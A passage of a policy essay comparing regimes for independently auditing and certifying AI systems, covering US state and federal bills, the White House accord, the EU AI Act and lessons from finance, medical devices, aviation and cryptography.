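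A condition that bans commercial purposes could exclude an auditor working for an insurer or a hospital, which are among the payers most likely to want the truth. Assessors should notify the provider after the test, with a list of the accounts they used, because earlier notice would let the provider prepare. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't keep those accounts open. Anthropic didn't need to sue OpenAI to end its access, and a provider's automatic systems might close an assessor's account after the first hundred harmful requests. Either the rule would have to limit suspensions as well, or a regulator could ask the provider to restore an assessor's accounts after they were closed, so that no one had to identify them in advance.

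A safe harbour would mainly help with claims about public products. An assessor would still need the provider's agreement, or a legal power to demand access, to examine logs, unreleased models or internal records.

### Pressure on public bodies

A government assessor doesn't need to win contracts from AI companies, but public ownership isn't enough to make it independent, as the US testing centre shows. The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

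ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

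Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The AP report gives no example of an altered finding. The centre has stopped publishing its results, however, and in August Congress began asking why. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports while they implemented a new executive order. Pausing reports can hide a bad result as well as editing them can, and it leaves outsiders no text to compare.

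The administration also controls who runs the centre. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Burns would have had a conflict of interest to manage, having worked at two of the companies under test. But any director whom the department can replace within days could lose the job over an unwelcome finding.

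The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and needs the companies' cooperation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre tests models under agreements with developers, and that it renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. So the companies can influence the centre's access to models, while the administration influences its leadership, budget and publications.

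The same person can apply both kinds of pressure. In early 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to work with the institute while Musk was leading a government cost-cutting effort that threatened the institute's staff. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the institute had so far escaped the cuts, partly because of support in Congress and the technology industry. Even if Musk never used his power over their jobs, the institute's staff could hardly have ignored it when they tested xAI's models.

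A law could protect a public assessor by giving its director a fixed term and setting a publication date for each result before the test begins. An administration could then delay a finding only by publicly breaking the law. Re-checks by assessors with different sponsors would also help, because a government can pressure its own testing centre and a provider can pressure an auditor it pays, but neither can easily pressure a foreign institute or a university.

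## Who has the power to demand, refuse and withdraw certification

An assessor can be free of all these pressures and still be unable to do anything about a bad result. Suppose a university team with its own funding tests the hypothetical provider's assistant and finds that 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer, twice the 0.5% limit. The team can publish its result. But the provider can decline to cooperate with any further tests, keep its filter logs private, and reply that the team's definition of "harmful" is too broad. It can also leave the 0.5% claim on its website and pay no penalty. To prevent all this, somebody would need five powers:

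- to require an audit, so that the provider can't opt out
- to compel access to logs, staff and internal systems
- to set the criteria, including what counts as harmful
- to refuse a certificate, or withdraw one
- to punish a provider that breaks the rules or makes false claims

Different bodies can hold the five powers. A legislature can require the audit, a standards body can set the criteria, and an attorney general can punish. The assessor needs none of these powers as long as someone with the power to act on its findings does so.

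The power to refuse a certificate matters only if something depends on having one, for example if the law requires one for sale, or if customers, insurers or courts give weight to it. A provider that can sell its assistant without a certificate loses little when a certifier refuses it one.

### California and Virginia

California's two new laws regulate assessors, not AI companies. According to the final text reproduced on GovBuddy, SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The law doesn't create a state AI commission, although some summaries, including one on the same page as the text, describe one.

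SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire a designated assessor or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill gives assessors no right of access and provides no penalty for AI companies. The agency will have procedures for suspending or ending an assessor's designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report, but this has no direct effect on the AI system.

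The agency also sets criteria only for assessors. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated assessors could test the 0.5% claim differently and reach different conclusions.

A company may still want an audit because, under SB 813, having had one under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from its AI system. The law covers assessors of any "AI system or model in operation", with no threshold for computing power or revenue and no restriction to catastrophic risks. A designated assessor could therefore certify the 0.5% claim for a deployed system, including its filter and router, if the provider asked.

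The companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to AB 1405, a test of the 0.5% claim would usually fall outside it, and the university team wouldn't have to register.

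Virginia considered a stronger scheme, in which a state technology agency could license assessors. HB 797 originally included this power, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026), but the version the Virginia General Assembly enacted only tells a legislative commission to study the idea, including whether licensing is feasible. A matching act, *Chapter 426*, requires the commission to report by 1 November 2026, and the state budgeted $25,000 for the work in *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

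### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to get outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, had passed the state House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

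The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

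The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The list of violations includes failing to have an audit but doesn't mention withholding documents from the auditor. The Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary documents doesn't meet the law's requirements.

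The company largely sets the criteria it is audited against. The law lists ten subjects that its safety framework must cover, such as its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify how strict the framework must be. The auditor then checks whether the company followed the framework and met the law's reporting duties. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass while one with a demanding framework fails.

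Nobody can refuse or withdraw a certificate, because the audit doesn't produce one, and a company can keep serving its model after a bad report. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement resembles a business registration more than a licence, since it contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The law entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they may not see the evidence behind a conclusion.

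SB 315 is mostly about models and company procedures, but an audit could cover the deployment layer in two ways. If a company promises in its framework to filter requests about biological weapons, the auditor has to check that it kept the promise. The section the company is audited against also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. To judge compliance with the whole section, an auditor would have to consider whether the company's public statements about that risk are true, which is close to certifying them. Neither check would be likely to cover the 0.5% claim unless the harmful requests concerned something like biological weapons.

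### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic could have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 and agreed in December to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

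The auditors may therefore start before they have any standards to audit against. The companies write the standards, and the auditors have no deadline. The pledges are voluntary, so the accord creates none of the five powers. Each company's contract with its auditor will presumably determine whether the audit covers filters and routing or only the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would create most of the powers that the accord lacks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

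The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, creates two kinds of outside check. Companies in the top tier would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered (totals over three years) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
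| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Assessor | A competent third party with no financial stake in the company | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Minimum frequency | Once a year | Every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences and set minimum requirements for frameworks. An earlier draft gave the licensing job to the director of the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

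The power to compel access is much stronger than in Illinois. A licensed assessor could ask for unredacted records, staff and systems, and a company that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The assessor would have to report any material limit on its access. It would also send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first.

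The criteria are less satisfactory. The bill's standard is whether a company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to measure either, so assessors could easily disagree. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The government could therefore reject poor methods, but it would have no common test to apply to all applicants.

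After an unfavourable report, the company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes. The assessor would then have seven days to decide whether that is enough. If the assessor decides it isn't, the bill doesn't automatically take the model off the market. The assessor must refer a case to the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, only if it finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A model with inadequate safeguards but no imminent risk could therefore stay in use. The Under Secretary's regulations might narrow this gap, since they must cover when corrective action is compulsory.

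The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

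These orders clearly apply to the deployment layer. They can cover particular users, purposes or channels of access, and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could suspend a model on an API that lacks a biology filter while leaving it available in an app that has one. By default, an order would also cover rounded and fine-tuned copies of the model, so a company couldn't avoid it by changing the weights slightly.

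The bill also treats some deployment changes as changes to the model. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, where the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples include adding a feature and releasing the weights. Loosening a biology filter might well qualify, but a new system prompt that makes an assistant ruder almost certainly wouldn't. The government would write detailed criteria, whereas in Illinois the company's own framework explains how it decides what qualifies.

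In exchange, states would lose much of their power in this area. The bill would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's two auditing laws might survive, because they put obligations on auditors instead of developers.

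Replacing the Illinois rule with the FRONTIER Act's could weaken the control of false claims. Illinois bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act penalises a developer's false statements only in the report it publishes with a new or substantially modified model, the disclosure statement it files with the government and, for top-tier companies, the report they submit after a licensed assessment. Under the federal rule, a misleading blog post about a filter would probably have to be challenged under general consumer law, which the bill leaves in place.

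OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including compulsory audits. The company had not backed a federal requirement of this kind before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities designate assessors called notified bodies, which examine certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A notified body can refuse to certify a system, and can later suspend or withdraw its certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. The certificate covers the system rather than the model alone, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

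However, notified bodies have a fairly small role. Providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as those that screen job applicants, assess their own systems. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it. A general-purpose assistant doesn't become high-risk just because its model is powerful, so the provider of the 0.5% assistant would normally need no certificate.

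The European Commission's AI Office oversees the models behind such assistants. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, including through access to the source code. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rules they enforce mostly concern the model, so a false claim about a chatbot's refusal rate might not break any of them.

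| Arrangement | Require an audit | Compel access | Set criteria | Refuse or withdraw | Punish the AI company | Reaches the deployment layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | No | For assessors | Assessor's designation | No | Yes, if the company volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | For auditors' conduct | Auditor's registration | No | Depends on the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, but enforcement is unclear | Mostly the company | No | Up to $3 million per violation | Indirectly |
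| White House accord | No | No | The company | No | No | Depends on the contract |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Government minimums, assessors' own methods | Assessor's licence; emergency orders against models | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an order | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| EU AI Act | For some high-risk systems | Yes | Law and technical standards | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes for high-risk systems, less for general-purpose models |

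None of the American measures would require anyone to certify the 0.5% claim. SB 813 covers that kind of claim but is voluntary, while the compulsory schemes deal with catastrophic risks.

### Authorising each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing deployments instead of models. Aircraft need a certificate before they fly, but a hospital can start using an AI system based on the vendor's assurances and an informal audit. Saparning argues that existing rules produce descriptions of AI systems but never a decision that a given system may operate in a given place for a given purpose. Even the EU's assessments are "document-based and episodic", which makes it hard to tell whether a system still complies later.

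The proposal, from January 2026, works as follows:

1. The applicant describes the deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use.
2. The applicant submits evidence such as test results, logs and monitoring plans. Software records a hash of each item, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. The system gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (how well its behaviour fits human goals and professional norms), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability.
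4. A regulator sets a minimum for each score, depending on the country and the field. The deployment fails if any score is too low, so good test results can't make up for a missing off switch. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the minimum.
5. An approved deployment gets a signed certificate with its scope, any conditions and an expiry date. Hospitals, insurers and regulators can check it automatically.
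6. The certificate can lapse or end early after a serious incident, a change outside the approved scope, or a discovery that the evidence was wrong.

Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme first, by declining in 2026 and 2027 to cover uncertified systems in places such as hospitals and ports. Governments would write it into law between 2027 and 2029.

Authorising a deployment fits the evidence about prompts, filters and routers better than licensing a model does, but the proposal has serious problems. The scoring rule is inconsistent as written. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes by scoring above the minimum. Taken literally, this means more dangerous systems would pass more easily. The scale must be meant to run the other way, but a rule with legal force needs to make that explicit.

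Hashes would also expose fewer fake audits than Saparning suggests. A mismatched hash would show that someone changed an audit after submitting it, but an audit that was false from the start would have a valid hash. An assessor would still have to check the evidence, and somebody would have to give that assessor access.

The scores are the hardest part. The paper relies on "standardised test suites" for all five, but few such tests exist even for narrow properties like refusal rates. It is unclear what evidence would justify scoring an assistant 70 rather than 60 for its effects on society. A consumer assistant also has no single intended use. The same product writes poems, explains medicines and helps with tax returns, and a regulator might want a different minimum score for each.

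A more modest version could limit each certificate to one deployment and one measurable claim, with an expiry date and a public record of whether the certificate is still valid. A regulator could require certificates first in fields where it already licenses products.

### Voluntary schemes

The best argument for voluntary schemes is speed. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors within four months of signing, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months between its governor's signature and the first required audits. Voluntary audits can also cover things that no law mentions yet, and auditors can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. This flexibility matters because researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, as the Center for Democracy and Technology explains in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*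 (2026). If a legislature wrote a specific test into law today, companies might have to pass a bad test for years.

The main objection to voluntary certification is that the companies with most to hide can opt out. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory audits and government-set standards. The letter is advocacy, but this point is hard to dispute, because a company can sign up while its results are good and leave when they aren't. Voluntary schemes are therefore more useful for developing methods than for producing results a regulator can rely on.

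### Licensed private assessors

Governments could require audits by licensed private assessors, who have expertise that governments lack. The government would then have to check only a handful of assessors instead of every product. Competing firms could also expand as demand grows, and a firm that wants to keep its licence has a reason to be careful. The Transparency Coalition compares these assessors to accounting firms, which risk their reputation when they vouch for a company's accounts.

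The FRONTIER Act would make this incentive unusually strong. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should discourage lenient reports, but it might also encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, leaving a regulator to work out which ones matter.

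The bill would shield assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that an assessor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would risk being liable for a billion-dollar disaster. But it leaves loss of the licence as the main sanction, and a government that has licensed only two or three assessors may be reluctant to revoke one's licence.

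The most serious objection is that the company still chooses and pays its assessor, so it can pick the most lenient licensed firm. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and calls for Congress's audit office to report every year on the assessors' independence and capacity. It doesn't provide for the random assignment or central payment that the Gujarat trial tested.

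A shortage of assessors could also delay the whole scheme. The top tier's duty to hire a licensed assessor starts up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so it never starts if nobody qualifies.

### Public licensing

Under public licensing, a government body would decide whether a provider may deploy a system. Of the three options, this is the only one in which a provider can't keep operating by ignoring a bad report or changing assessors. A public licensor can also consider harm to people who never bought the product, which the provider and its customers have little reason to consider. Because the licensor writes the criteria, every company must meet the same standard.

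A licensor would need staff and tests that most governments don't have. In its review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating AI risks and controlling deployment. Without good tests, a licensor would have to choose between delaying useful products and approving them based on paperwork. It would also be exposed to political pressure, as the US testing centre has been, and would be a much more attractive target because it could shut down a company's main product, while the centre only publishes reports.

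A regulator could avoid some of these problems by licensing claims instead of products. The provider of the 0.5% assistant would be free to launch it without a licence but couldn't advertise a refusal rate without a current certificate. If a retest found a rate of 1%, the regulator would withdraw the certificate, and the provider would have to correct the claim and tell its customers, while the assistant stayed online. A mistaken withdrawal would do far less damage than a mistaken shutdown, so the regulator could act sooner and on weaker evidence. A provider could escape the rule by making no claims, so for risks serious enough to justify it, the law would have to require a claim as well as a certificate.

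## What audits in finance, medicine, aviation and security offer as models

Supporters of AI audits often point to industries where companies already need an outsider's approval. An argument for the FRONTIER Act published by Fortune (2026) uses the example of Boeing, which wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. But Boeing did much of the certification work on its 737 MAX itself, and two of the aircraft crashed.

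Financial audit, medical devices, aviation and cryptography all have decades of experience with deciding who should check whom, and all four have had instructive failures. Their systems differ in what the certificate covers, who appoints and pays the assessor, what access the assessor gets, what triggers a new review of the certificate, and who checks the assessor.

### Financial audit

A company whose shares trade publicly in the US must have an independent accounting firm examine its annual accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair under accounting rules. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls meant to keep the accounts accurate. Brundage and colleagues see a direct parallel with AI, in which system cards correspond to the accounts and safety measures to the controls.

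Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after using partnerships run by its own executives to hide debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so it was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. An investigation for Enron's board found evidence that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, according to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen dismissed the investigation as a "self-review" designed to shift blame. That response was self-serving, but it was fair to point out that Enron's own board had commissioned the investigation. The Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight, records that Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings. Andersen also went out of business, eliminating another 28,000 jobs.

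Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Company managers also no longer choose the auditor. A committee of directors independent of management now appoints, pays and oversees it (Center for Audit Quality, 2021), though the money still comes from the company. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, which is a serious threat because the company needs one to meet its legal duties.

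The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes bad auditors. Exactly two of its five members must be accountants or former accountants, and none may share in an audit firm's profits. The U.S. Congress funded it with a fee on listed companies, proportional to their market value, so the board doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. A separate private body, funded in the same way, writes the accounting rules.

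The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year. A deficient audit is one in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
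| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, so the rates for all of a firm's audits are probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Even so, inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The figure for audits of brokerage firms was 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). These rates are high for a profession with settled rules and more than a century of practice.

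Whether the recent improvement is real is unclear. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

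Other explanations are possible. Inspectors may have picked easier audits, for instance, which would lower the rate without any improvement or interference. But the board seems to have become less strict in other ways. Its financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

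The SEC's power over the board makes Kramer's suspicion hard to dismiss. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget and can cancel its penalties. The 2002 act let the SEC remove a board member only for misconduct or an unjustified failure to enforce the rules, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. Confidentiality adds to the doubt, because criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret by law if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. This encourages firms to fix problems, but investors can't tell a well-run firm from one that has just been told to improve.

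### Medical devices

In the EU, manufacturers of most products declare that their own products meet safety rules and put the CE mark on them. They must base the declaration on tests, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. For riskier products, including implants, a notified body must check the manufacturer's work first. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors.

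The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that went into hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and during that time never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

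TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and approved the file describing the implant's design. Both could be in order even if the factory used a different silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier that never looked at invoices or implants was unlikely to find such evidence. In France, however, a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021 to some women who had received the implants.

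By then the EU had rewritten its rules in a 2017 regulation on medical devices. The regulation requires a notified body to visit the manufacturer at least once a year and to make at least one unannounced visit every five years, when it must test samples of the product. A manufacturer needs approval for substantial changes, and certificates last no more than five years. The regulation also tightened the supervision of notified bodies, with experts from other countries joining the national authority's assessments of them.

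A certifier would be in TÜV Rheinland's position if it only read the hypothetical AI provider's description of its filter and checked that staff followed their procedures. The documents could accurately describe a filter that the provider had switched off. To find out, the certifier would need to examine the answers that users receive, or logs that someone has checked against those answers.

### Aviation

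Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the plane's design meets detailed safety rules. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees are supposed to act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them, and by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing also selected them.

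Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who wanted to stay on schedule often overruled technical experts.

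Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor's reading was wrong. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Some of the FAA's engineers learned of the increase only after the first crash, so the assessment they had relied on described a much weaker system than the one in service. The FAA had also certified the whole aircraft as a modification of a 1960s design, which let Boeing avoid some newer requirements.

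In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. It also required the FAA to individually approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

Aviation is still a useful model. Commercial flying in rich countries is exceptionally safe, and Brundage and colleagues attribute this to many overlapping protections, such as approval of new designs, compulsory reporting of accidents and publicly funded research. Delegating checks to the manufacturer makes sense because its engineers know the aircraft best. It becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer has the expertise to question them, and government salaries make that expertise hard to keep. The FAA did have the power to stop the product, and it grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 until late 2020.

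### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product, such as a chip or a piece of software, that encrypts data and handles the keys. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under a programme that NIST runs with Canada's cyber security centre. An international standard sets the requirements, accredited private laboratories test the modules, and NIST validates the results and lists them in a public registry (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*).

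In NIST's validation of cryptographic modules, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, as in medical devices, but the laboratory doesn't issue the certificate. It gets the design documents and source code, tests the module and sends a report to NIST. NIST's reviewers can ask questions or refuse a certificate, so a lenient laboratory can't guarantee its client a pass. A vendor without a certificate can still sell to private customers but loses most federal business.

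Reviewing every report takes time, and vendors have often waited more than a year after the laboratory finished its work. NIST began issuing interim certificates with shorter terms in 2024 to reduce the queue.

The delay matters most for security fixes. A certificate names an exact version of the module and the platforms on which the laboratory tested it. When a vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired version needs its own approval, even if only a few lines changed. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Because certificates don't carry over to repaired versions, NIST has a faster route for security fixes, and in 2025 the government's programme for approving cloud services adopted a policy that gives providers more room to use patched versions.

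Validation has also missed serious faults. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak keys since at least 2012, although products with the flaw held certificates under both the American programme and the Common Criteria. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 is a closer parallel to AI. It let attackers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library with a validated module. The flaw was in code outside that module, so the certificate was accurate even though the servers were exposed. Similarly, an evaluation of a model can be accurate even if the deployed system is faulty.

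### The four regimes side by side

| | Financial audit (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Aircraft (US) | Cryptographic modules (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A year's accounts and, at larger companies, the controls behind them | The quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design | The design of an aircraft type | One version of a module on named platforms |
| Who appoints and pays | Independent directors appoint; the company pays | The manufacturer does both | The FAA decides; the manufacturer pays the staff who do much of the work | The vendor picks and pays the laboratory; NIST decides |
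| Access | Company records; the auditor can decline to give an opinion | Factory and design file; samples at unannounced visits since the reform | Designs, tests and factories, though the FAA relies heavily on what it is told | Source code, design documents and the module |
| What reopens it | The next year's audit, or the discovery of an error | A substantial change, or expiry within five years | A design change, or a safety order | A change to the module, or expiry, usually after five years |
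| Who checks the checkers | The PCAOB, under the SEC | National authorities, with experts from other countries | The FAA for delegated staff; Congress and an inspector general for the FAA | NIST accredits laboratories and reviews each report |
| How it has failed | Enron: the auditor also sold consulting | PIP: nobody tested the implants | 737 MAX: weak oversight of delegated work | Long queues; patched versions without certificates; missed flaws |

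The company pays for most of the checking in every column. The regimes differ more in how they limit the harm this can do. Aviation and cryptography leave the final decision to a government body, and finance has an inspector who reopens finished audits. EU medical device regulation had the weakest safeguards of this kind during the PIP fraud.

### What to borrow for AI, and what to leave

The most useful practice to borrow from finance is the inspection of finished audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation. For the 0.5% claim, an inspector could sample certificates, regrade the stored answers and publish how often each assessor lacked the evidence for its conclusion. This would work even with only a few assessors, and the inspector wouldn't have to test every product. Given the PCAOB's recent history,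 useful additions might include a fixed publication date and a public note whenever someone above the inspectors changes a finding.

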